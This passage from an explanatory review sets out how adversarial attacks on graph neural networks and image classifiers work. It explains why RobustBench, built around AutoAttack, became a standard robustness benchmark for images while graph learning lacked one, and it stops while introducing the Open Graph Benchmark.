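# Why Graph Neural Networks Had No Standard Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness When Image Classifiers Did

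## What does it mean to attack a graph neural network?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as papers that cite one another or accounts that send each other money. It makes a prediction about each item by repeatedly combining the item's data with the data of the items linked to it. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, list fraud detection and the classification of scientific papers among the uses of such models. They also point out that adversaries are common on the web, where graph models are widely used, and that attacks there take little effort.

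Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep its predictions correct when somebody deliberately tampers with the input. By 2021, image classifiers had a standard benchmark for it, with a common set of tests and a public ranking. Benchmarks for graph models measured performance but not robustness. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) noted this gap and proposed a benchmark to fill it. The gap existed partly because so many different things can count as an attack on a graph.

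### One step of a graph convolutional network

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Two matrices describe it. The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per node, with $A_{ij} = 1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node, listing that node's attributes. In Cora, a small citation graph used throughout this literature, the nodes are 2,708 papers, the edges are 5,429 citation links, and the features describe each paper's words. The usual task is node classification, which in Cora means predicting the topics of the remaining papers given the topics of a few.

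Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the most widely used GNNs and a frequent target of attacks. On Cora they trained it with labels for only 20 papers in each of seven topics. One layer of a GCN takes a weighted average over a node and its neighbours, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights, and applies a simple non-linear function:

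$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\, \tilde d_j}}\; h_j W\Big)$$

Here $h_j$ is the current vector of node $j$ (in the first layer, its row of $X$), $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$, $\tilde d_i$ is the number of those neighbours plus one, $W$ holds the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is typically a function that sets negative numbers to zero. The weight of each link depends on how many links both of its ends have, so this is not exactly a plain average, but it is close enough to treat as one for a first look.

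In an invented citation graph, each paper is about either "theory" or "neural networks". A paper's score is the number of theory words it contains minus the number of network words. The model averages the scores of a paper and its neighbours and predicts "theory" if the result is positive. Paper P, a theory paper, has a score of +1 and two neighbours with scores of +2 and 0. The average is (1 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1, so the model correctly predicts "theory". An attacker then adds one edge from P to a paper with a score of −5. The average becomes (1 + 2 + 0 − 5)/4 = −0.5, and the model predicts "neural networks" even though P's text hasn't changed.

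Paper Q also has a score of +1, but it has twenty neighbours, each with a score of +1. Its average is 21/21 = 1, the same as P's. The same malicious edge brings it down to 16/22, or about 0.73, and the prediction stands. The attacker would need five such edges to flip it. (Ngo, Alom and colleagues report the same tendency for real models: *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) describes high-degree nodes, i.e. those with many neighbours, as typically harder to attack.)

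Under the true GCN weights, the attack's success also depends on how many links the hostile paper has, so an attacker has to choose that paper with some care. Suppose that after the attack, P, its two old neighbours and the hostile paper each have three links. Then every $\tilde d$ equals 4, every weight is 1/4, and the result is −0.5 as before. But if the hostile paper has 24 links, its weight falls to $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 25} = 1/10$, the total is 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25, and the attack fails.

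GCNs usually have two layers. The second repeats the step on the output of the first, so the prediction for a node depends on everything within two links of it. An attacker can therefore change that prediction by altering only the node's neighbours, which has no counterpart in ordinary image classification.

### From altered images to altered graphs

The idea of an adversarial example comes from work on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They found such changes, mostly too small to see, for every picture they tried. In one set, the image classifier AlexNet labeled every altered picture an ostrich. They called the altered pictures "adversarial examples". Networks with a different design, or trained on different pictures, also misclassified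 many of them.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) turned the search for such examples into a single calculation. The method computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then changes every pixel by $\epsilon$, the maximum allowed, in the direction that increases it. An $\epsilon$ of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, was enough to change the label that a network trained on ImageNet photographs gave to a picture.

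On a graph the attacker changes $A$, $X$ or both. Zheng and colleagues write the attacker's problem roughly as follows, where $f$ is the model and $A'$ and $X'$ are the altered matrices:

$$\max_{A',\,X'} \; \#\{\, i : f(A', X')_i \neq f(A, X)_i \,\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(A', A) \le \Delta_A, \;\; d(X', X) \le \Delta_X$$

The attacker tries to make as many predictions as possible wrong within a budget that limits changes to edges to $\Delta_A$ and changes to features to $\Delta_X$. This formula counts a prediction as wrong if it differs from the model's prediction on the clean graph. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, instead count predictions that differ from the true label. The two counts can differ only on nodes that the model misclassified on the clean graph.

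A budget may limit the changes to the whole graph (a global budget), to each node (a local budget), or both. Its size varies widely between studies. On Cora-ML, a variant of Cora with 7,981 edges, a budget of 5% of the edges allows 399 changes. An attacker targeting a single paper with two citations might be allowed four changes.

### The choices in a threat model

The budget is one part of a threat model, which is a description of what an attacker knows, wants and is allowed to change. The rest of the threat model consists of a few other choices, each of which can change a test's result.

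Timing comes first. In an evasion attack the model has finished training, its weights stay fixed, and the attacker alters the graph on which it then makes predictions. In a poisoning attack the attacker alters the graph before training, so that the model learns from corrupted data. A fraudster who opens new accounts to slip past a bank's finished model practises evasion; one who plants misleading transactions in next year's training data practises poisoning. Mathematically, poisoning nests one optimisation inside another, because every candidate graph leads to a different trained model:

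$$\max_{A'} \; \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A', X)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A', X)\big)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and the two $\ell$ terms are the quantities that the attacker wants to raise and that training lowers.

The same changes to a graph can do much more damage when made before training (poisoning) than after it (evasion). Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, used a poisoning attack to alter 25% of the edges of Cora-ML, then separated the effect on the graph from the effect on the model's weights. A model trained on the original graph still reached 83% accuracy on the altered graph, against 85% on the original. A model trained on the altered graph reached only 52%, even when tested on the original graph.

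Attacks also differ in their aim. A targeted attack tries to change the prediction for one chosen node, such as an account that a fraudster wants to pass as honest. A global attack tries to lower accuracy across all test nodes. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) divides targeted attacks into direct attacks, which alter the target itself, and influencer attacks, which alter only other nodes and affect the target through its neighbourhood.

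Attacks also differ in how they change the graph. In a modification attack, the attacker adds or removes edges between existing nodes, or edits their features. In an injection attack, the attacker leaves the existing graph unchanged and adds new nodes with their own edges. The budget then limits the number of new nodes, the number of edges per node and the range of the new features. Zheng and colleagues consider injection more realistic because altering existing nodes requires authority over them, whereas on many platforms anyone can open an account.

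Finally, attackers differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's weights and any defense. Ngo and colleagues define a gray-box attacker as one who has the training data and labels but not the model, and a black-box attacker as one who has neither the model's parameters nor the labels. Zheng and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who has the graph and the training labels and may also send the model a limited number of queries. The black-box setting in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark is therefore close to the gray-box setting in Ngo and colleagues', so comparing results by these names alone is misleading.

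In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the model trains a stand-in, called a surrogate, computes the harmful changes on it, and hopes they also work on the real model. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the particular defense it is meant to break.

Apart from differences between attackers, the learning task itself can be transductive or inductive. In the transductive setting, the training graph includes the test nodes, with their features and edges but without their labels. On Cora, for example, the training graph contains all 2,708 papers, and the model predicts the missing topics. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are absent until test time, as when new users join a network after its owner has trained the model. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) associates poisoning mainly with the transductive setting and evasion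 with the inductive one. Evasion can also be tested in the transductive setting, but a model can then appear robust merely by memorising the clean graph.

There are two options each for an attack's timing, aim and means, and three for the attacker's knowledge, which makes 24 combinations. The two learning settings double that to 48, not counting different attack budgets.

### Nettack and Metattack

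Much of the later work used two early attacks as points of comparison. Both use the same surrogate model, a two-layer GCN without the nonlinearity between its layers, and both make their changes one at a time.

Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues published in 2018, is a targeted attack. At each step it computes how far each permitted edge or feature change would push the target's score from its current class towards the highest-scoring wrong class. It makes the most damaging change and repeats until the budget runs out. With a budget of the target's number of neighbours plus two, the share of targets that a GCN classified correctly on Cora-ML fell from 90% to 1%, even after retraining on the altered graph. When the attack could alter only five neighbours of the target and not the target itself, 67% were still classified correctly.

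Metattack, from Zügner and Günnemann's 2019 paper, is a global poisoning attack. It treats the adjacency matrix as a setting of the training procedure and computes how a small change in each entry would affect the model's error *after* training. It then adds or removes the edge that would increase the error most, and repeats the process. With 5% of the edges changed, the error of a GCN on Cora-ML rose from 16.6% to 24.5%. Roughly 80% of the changes were insertions, most of them between papers of different classes, as in the example above.

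Both methods remain reference points, but neither is the strongest attack available. Mujkanovic and colleagues observe that greedy attacks like these, which never revise an earlier pick, tend to be relatively weak. They often did more damage by using Metattack's calculation in a search that adjusts many edges together. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) still uses Nettack as a baseline for its own attack, which changes only features. That attack beat Nettack in all 20 targeted comparisons on Cora and Citeseer (a second citation graph) and was up to about 70 times as fast.

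The table sets the two attacks beside the two benchmarks discussed so far.

| Work | Timing | Aim | Means | Learning setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zügner and colleagues (Nettack) | evasion and poisoning | one node | edges and features | transductive |
| Zügner and Günnemann (Metattack) | poisoning | all test nodes | mainly edges | transductive |
| Zheng and colleagues | evasion | all test nodes | edges, or injected nodes | inductive |
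| Ngo and colleagues | evasion and poisoning | chosen nodes | edges or features | transductive |

The two benchmarks have different aims and learning settings and overlap only partly in other respects, so a score on one cannot replace a score on the other.

### Upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of correct predictions when nobody has tampered with the input. Robust accuracy is the share that stay correct under every change within the budget. Robust accuracy is hard to measure because an attack tries only some of those changes.

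If a model classifies 80 of 100 test nodes correctly on the clean graph and an attacker flips 30 of those predictions within the budget, robust accuracy is at most 50%. It may be lower, because a better attack might flip some of the remaining 50. An attack thus gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack gives a tighter one. *EvA* (2025) searches for harmful edges with an evolutionary method, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions. It reports outperforming earlier attacks on the CoraML graph, including the widely used gradient-based attack PR-BCD. Where that holds, robust accuracies measured only with the older attacks were too high.

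A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change within the budget can alter a given prediction. Bojchevski and Günnemann start from the margin, the model's score for a node's class minus its score for another class, and ask how small it can become over all permitted graphs. If the margin stays positive against every other class, the prediction is safe.

Suppose the budget is one added edge and no paper scores below −5. Under the plain average, the most damaging edge for paper Q is the one already considered, which leaves its score at 0.73, so Q has a certificate, but P does not. If certificates cover 35 of the 100 test nodes, robust accuracy is between 35% and 50%. The 15 nodes that make up the difference may be safe but unproven, or vulnerable to an attack that nobody has found yet.

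The smallest margin is much harder to compute for a real GNN, so most methods compute a lower bound on it instead. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) does this for changes to features by simplifying the network so that the bound is easy to calculate. If the bound is positive, no adversarial example exists within the budget. Bojchevski and Günnemann handle changes to edges for a family of models whose scores depend on the graph in a simple way. Their method computes the margin exactly when there are only local budgets, but gives a lower bound when there is a global budget.

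Certificates against poisoning also exist. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) takes a vote over subgraphs and bases its guarantee on the winning class's lead. If one class has 41 votes and the runner-up has 30, no poisoning of size five or less can change the outcome, because the attack would have to switch at least half of the 11-vote lead, which means six votes.

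Exact methods would close the gap between the two bounds by determining whether each node is robust. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) applied such a method to GNNs that combine neighbours in different ways. When the attacker could delete edges, models that take the mean were markedly less robust than the others on Cora, Citeseer and a fraud dataset from Amazon. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) improved on the speed of the state of the art, but still described exact verification as limited to very small GNNs, such as those with three layers. When neither a certificate nor an exact method is available, the reliability of a reported robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attacks tried.

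## How did image classification get a standard robustness benchmark?

Researchers often tested defenses for image classifiers with attacks that were too weak, so the robust accuracies they reported were too high. From 2017 on, a few researchers kept breaking these defenses with better attacks. Many of the rules of RobustBench, the benchmark that followed in 2020, came from those failures.

Most of this work used three image datasets: MNIST (70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The most common budget is a limit in the maximum norm, so the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, $\epsilon$ is usually 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an 8-bit image.

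The usual attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the single calculation of Goodfellow and colleagues in smaller steps:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the model's error on the true label $y$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $P$ moves any pixel outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range. The method depends on the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which gives the direction to change each pixel.

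### How the early defenses failed

Some early defenses tried to detect adversarial pictures and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-tested ten of these detectors. One worked by training the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of the adversarial pictures from an attacker who did not know about it. On CIFAR-10, this detector and a similar one had to reject 40% of clean pictures to catch 70% of adversarial ones.

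Carlini and Wagner then considered an attacker who knows the detector. This attacker optimises the picture using one loss function for both fooling the classifier and evading the detector. Against such attacks, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identified a common reason why defenses looked stronger than they were. A defense has obfuscated gradients if its design makes the gradient useless to an attacker. PGD then fails to find adversarial pictures, even though they still exist within the budget.

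Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture. A very small change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But a larger change can still affect the rounded value. For example, raising a pixel from 0.54 to 0.57 makes it round to 0.6 instead of 0.5. To attack this defense, Athalye and colleagues run the rounding step as normal but compute the gradient as if the step did nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to find adversarial pictures. They call the technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

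Changing each picture at random before classifying it can have a similar effect, because the gradient from a single run is unreliable and the attacker has to average over many runs. Other defenses pass the picture through a network repeatedly, which amounts to using one extremely deep network whose gradients become either tiny or enormous. Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem by describing the picture with different variables, for which the gradient stays usable.

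They tried these techniques on nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attackers, but none came with a certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), four of the broken defenses kept between 0% and 9% accuracy when used on their own.

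Adversarial training, in the version of Madry and colleagues, kept 47% at the same budget. This method attacks the model throughout training and trains it on the altered pictures, so that it looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the worst-case error low:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

Defenses continued to fail after 2018. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts a later evaluation in which adaptive attacks broke all thirteen defenses tested, which dated from 2018 to 2020. Several of the defenses' developers had already tried adaptive attacks, but their tests evidently missed the weaknesses.

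### Testing guidance and the DEEPSEC dispute

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned this experience into a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They recommended that researchers state a precise threat model, attack their own defense with full knowledge of how it works, and release their code and trained models. The checklist also includes simple tests that can expose a faulty attack, such as checking that a larger perturbation budget never makes the attack less successful. A black-box attack should not beat a white-box attack, since the white-box attacker knows strictly more. If it does, the defense is probably masking its gradients.

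Carlini and colleagues warned against following the list mechanically, and they did not expect authors' tests of their own defenses to be enough. They estimated that for every ten papers proposing defenses, only one paper set out to re-test earlier defenses. Re-testing was also slow. For the ICLR 2018 study, rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as attacking them.

A shared platform could have saved much of that work. DEEPSEC, which Ling and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019, collected many attacks and defenses behind a common interface and compared them. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, argued that its results were misleading, mainly because it scored each defense by its average accuracy over many attacks, when a real attacker would use the attack that works.

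Averaging accuracy across attacks can hide a defense's weakness. If a defense keeps 90% accuracy against nine weak attacks and 0% against a strong one, its average is 81%, although anyone with the strong attack can defeat it every time. The tester could raise the average further by adding more weak attacks.

Even the result of the strongest single attack can be too generous. Suppose that a model classifies four pictures correctly, attack A fools it on the first two, and attack B fools it on the other two. Each attack leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can use both leaves 0%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst case separately for each picture:

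$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks, and the term in the sum is 1 only if the model classifies image $i$ correctly under every attack.

Carlini had first criticized DEEPSEC's use of averages on its GitHub page, in *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (2019). DEEPSEC's maintainer replied that security in practice is relative, since people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP although neither is secure against every attack. Carlini agreed that robustness comes in degrees but answered that worst-case accuracy already measures them. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, worst-case accuracy was roughly 45% for Madry and colleagues' model and 9% for another defense, PixelDefend. Carlini's argument is stronger, because an average over attacks depends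 on which attacks the tester included.

DEEPSEC had other problems too. It computed the attacks on an undefended model and then replayed them on the defended ones, so it measured transfer attacks while describing the test as white-box. Some of the code was also faulty. On MNIST, DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, but Carlini's implementation reached 66% on the same model. Some budgets were also too large to be meaningful. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture the same solid grey, so no classifier can do better than chance.

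*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) compared defenses more carefully, using 15 attacks and 16 models. It plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget and the number of attack iterations or queries to the model, rather than reporting a single score. Two defenses could switch rank along these curves, so a comparison at one setting could not establish which was more robust in general. The adversarially trained models were still the most robust overall.

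### AutoAttack

Researchers still lacked a strong test that they could run without tuning. Croce and Hein (2020) set out to build one in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check have increased the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best picture so far. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

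Cross-entropy has a different weakness. When a model is extremely confident in the correct class, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by 1,000 changes none of its predictions, but it can blind PGD in this way. Croce and Hein therefore introduced a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (logits are the raw class scores):

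$$\text{DLR loss} = \frac{s_{\text{rival}} - s_{\text{true}}}{s_{\text{1st}} - s_{\text{3rd}}}$$

The loss is the score of the best wrong class minus the score of the true class, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 10, 8 and 5, where the true class scores 10, the loss is (8 − 10)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. Multiplying all three scores by 1,000 doesn't change it.

AutoAttack consists of four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy and one with a form of the new loss that targets particular wrong classes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that uses random search instead of gradients, so hiding gradients alone cannot stop it.

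RobustBench runs the four in that order and tries each attack only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed on. This gives the worst case for each picture without wasting time on pictures the model has already misclassified. A CIFAR-10 model from Pang and colleagues shows why one attack is not enough. Its accuracy was 93.52% on clean pictures and 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which looks like excellent robustness, but Auto-PGD with the new loss reduced it to 0%.

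Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, using the same settings for every model. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The exception differed by only 0.03 points, and the original paper had used an attack that required far more computation. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

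### The rules of RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, October 2020) describes a public leaderboard with fixed tasks, so that models are compared under the same threat model. In the maximum-norm rankings, an attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and by at most 4/255 for ImageNet. Other rankings limit the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, or test common corruptions, which are forms of image damage that can occur without an attacker.

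The attacker has white-box access, and the leaderboard reports upper bounds on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues left out certificates, whose lower bounds are often far below a model's actual robustness. To be listed, researchers must have a public paper and share their trained model, which the maintainers test themselves.

The maintainers also place three restrictions on which models may enter. All of them exclude defenses that can make the standard attacks fail without making the model more robust, and they closely match the kinds of obfuscated gradient that Athalye and colleagues had described.

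- **The model must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input.** If it does not, three of AutoAttack's four attacks have nothing to follow. A tester would have to rely on black-box attacks, which usually do less well, or on methods such as BPDA, which are hard to standardise because someone has to adapt them to each defense.
- **The model must be deterministic when it makes a prediction.** A randomised model may give the same picture different labels on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes. Averaging gradients over many runs often helps, but is not always sufficient.
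- **The model must not run an optimisation loop when it makes a prediction.** Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive. Testers usually need a combination of loss functions that they have designed by hand for that one defense.

These rules exclude randomised defenses, however good, even though randomness can sometimes improve robustness and plays a part in some certificates. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that such restrictions may bias the leaderboard. They preferred a reliable ranking of some defenses to an unreliable ranking of all of them, and said they would relax the rules once dependable standard tests existed for the excluded kinds.

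AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a model that satisfies all three rules. On a model from Xiao and colleagues, Square Attack found many adversarial images that the gradient-based attacks had missed, which is one of the warning signs in the 2019 checklist. AutoAttack measured the model's robust accuracy at 18.50%, compared with 52.4% in the original paper. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

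The maintainers then added an automatic flag. If Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have run, AutoAttack prints a warning, and the leaderboard marks the result as potentially unreliable. The maintainers also invite anyone to submit results from adaptive attacks, especially for flagged models. If an outside attack does better than AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows the lower accuracy in a separate column.

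This combination set RobustBench apart from its predecessors. An earlier site, RobustML, had relied entirely on outside researchers to test defenses, and they did so too rarely to keep it up to date. Competitions in 2017 and 2018 had ended on fixed dates, so they could not include later defenses. By the 2021 version of their paper, Croce and colleagues had collected more than 120 evaluations and offered over 80 of the models for download. The downloads spared later researchers much of the rebuilding that had slowed the ICLR study.

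### Are AutoAttack's changes too easy to detect?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters pictures so heavily that a simple detector would stop it in practice. Their detector uses a Fourier transform to measure how strongly patterns of different frequencies appear in a picture, then passes these measurements to a standard classifier. They counted the attacks that both fooled the image model and escaped the detector.

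On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the undefended image model every time, but the best version of the picture-based detector caught all of its pictures. The detector missed 53% of the pictures from DeepFool and 43% of those from an attack by Carlini and Wagner, both older than AutoAttack. AutoAttack was also easier to detect at higher resolution. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 pixels across, 11% of its attacks went undetected, compared with about 4% at 64 pixels. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that results on small images might not carry over to practical uses.

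The main weakness of this argument is that none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner tested this situation in 2017 and found that detectors that worked against an unaware attacker failed against one who targeted them. The 2019 guidance rejects tests with unaware attackers as evidence of security, and expresses regret that the earlier paper did not make this clear. A classifier with a detector in front of it is a new defense and needs to be tested with an adaptive attack designed for it.

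The comparison between attacks is also uneven. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, which is tiny against an undefended model. Auto-PGD looks for the most damaging change within the budget, so it tends to make a much larger change than necessary. This probably explains part of the difference in detection, but not necessarily all of it, since Lorenz and colleagues still found AutoAttack at a disadvantage at other budgets.

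Their point about practical relevance is harder to dismiss, because the budget of 8/255 is meant to keep a picture's true label the same, not to imitate a real attacker. Carlini and colleagues had conceded in 2019 that robustness within such a budget does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. They defended the budget by arguing that a model that fails even this narrow test will almost certainly fail broader ones. A high rank on RobustBench is therefore necessary for a robust image classifier but falls well short of showing that it is safe to deploy.

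### The leaderboard since 2021

In the 2021 version of the RobustBench paper, the best CIFAR-10 model against maximum-norm attacks had 92.23% clean accuracy and 66.56% robust accuracy. Leading models from 2021 to early 2025 had robust accuracies of roughly 60% to 75% on this task, so even the best failed on about a quarter of the pictures under attack. In February 2026, RobustBench's maintainers were still offering to add better attacks and adaptive evaluations to complement the standard test.

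The best entries in 2021 were all variants of adversarial training, and the method still has no clear successor. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes it as robust in practice, but says that it requires a lot of compute for large models, protects poorly against kinds of attack not used in training, and lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

The benchmark did not end bad evaluations elsewhere, either. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, examined a newly accepted paper that reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5. At that budget, the attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, so no model can score above about 10% on ten classes. Changing one line of the paper's evaluation code reduced the defense's accuracy to 0%.

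Croce and colleagues expected the structure and principles of RobustBench to suit other fields, such as language processing and malware detection. They did not mention graphs, where an edge is either present or absent, so an attacker cannot change it by a small fraction such as 8/255.

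## What did the existing graph benchmarks measure?

When Zheng and colleagues published the Graph Robustness Benchmark in November 2021, they wrote that two established benchmarks for graph models, the Open Graph Benchmark (OGB) and Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks, mainly evaluated performance, without regard to robustness. In an appendix, they added that graph learning, unlike image classification, still had no benchmark for adversarial robustness.

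In 2021, GNNs still lacked a permanent test with fixed conditions, in which anyone could compare a new method with the old ones. Researchers had already published many attacks and defenses for GNNs, and the KDD Cup 2020, a data-mining competition, had included a contest in attacking and defending models on a large academic graph. Zheng and colleagues also checked the right two benchmarks, which *Graph Learning Indexer* (2022) described as perhaps the most widely used collections.

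### Unreliable comparisons of clean accuracy

Both benchmarks were created because researchers could not yet reliably tell which GNN was the most accurate on clean data, a more basic problem than attacks. Many papers used the same three citation graphs (Cora, Citeseer and PubMed) and the same split of the nodes into a training set for fitting the model's weights, a validation set for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and a test set for measuring the final accuracy.

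Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018), in *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, examined how much the results depended on that one split. They used the same training procedure to compare the GCN with other GNNs, including GAT and MoNet, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour. The table shows each model's accuracy (%) on the usual split and on a random split of the same size.

| Model | Cora, usual | Cora, other | Citeseer, usual | Citeseer, other | PubMed, usual | PubMed, other |
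|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9 | 79.0 | 69.5 | 68.6 | 79.0 | 69.5 |
| GAT | 82.8 | 77.9 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
| MoNet | 82.2 | 77.9 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 77.7 | 70.7 |

On the usual split, GAT has the highest accuracy on Cora and Citeseer, and the GCN has the highest on PubMed. On the other split, the GCN has the highest accuracy on Cora and Citeseer, and MoNet has the highest on PubMed. The GCN's accuracy on PubMed differs by 9.5 points between the two splits, far more than the models differ from each other on either split.

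Shchur and colleagues then ran every model on eight datasets, with 100 random splits each and 20 sets of random starting weights per split. The plain GCN, the oldest and simplest of the main models, performed slightly better than the others on average. A single run could also give a misleading result. On a graph of Amazon photo products, GAT usually did about as well as the other GNNs, but its accuracy was below 40% in 138 of 2,000 runs.

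In *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019) found similar problems in graph classification, where the model labels a whole graph, such as a molecule. They re-tested five GNNs on nine datasets in more than 47,000 training runs. Their main concern was that published work often used the same data to choose a model's settings and to measure its accuracy. For example, the paper that introduced GIN, a popular GNN, had reported accuracy on the validation data.

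Validation accuracy is usually too high because the researcher has picked the settings that scored best on the same data. One of the nine datasets, ENZYMES, has only 600 graphs, so each validation set in the re-test held 54. With so few graphs, chance typically moves a score by six or seven points. A researcher who tries dozens of settings and keeps the best is likely to keep a lucky one, and its score will probably drop on new data.

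Errica and colleagues also included simple baselines that ignore edges. On three of the four chemical datasets, no GNN beat the baseline. On PROTEINS, the baseline reached 75.8% and the best GNN 73.7%. Scores varied by several points between test sets, so this does not show that the baseline was better, but there is no sign that the GNNs gained anything from the edges. On the fourth dataset, NCI1, the edges clearly helped, with GIN reaching 80.0% and the baseline 69.8%.

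These baselines also matter for robustness because they ignore the edges, so changing the edges can't affect them. Using the edges gives a GNN an extra weakness, which is only justified if the GNN is more accurate than such a baseline.

The lessons about splits and settings apply equally to attacks. If changing the split can move accuracy by several points, a three-point drop on a single split is very weak evidence that an attack works. Federico Errica later co-wrote Ngo and colleagues' 2026 re-evaluation of attacks, which adopts the practices of both earlier studies. GNN evaluation is still unstable even on clean data, and *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal* (2026) tries to stabilize it.

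### The Open Graph Benchmark

In *Open Graph Benchmark*, Hu, Fey and colleagues (2020) set out to replace the old datasets, which they considered too small, inconsistently split and in some cases faulty. According to an earlier study they cite, 42% of the nodes in Cora and 62% in Citeseer leak information between their features and their labels.

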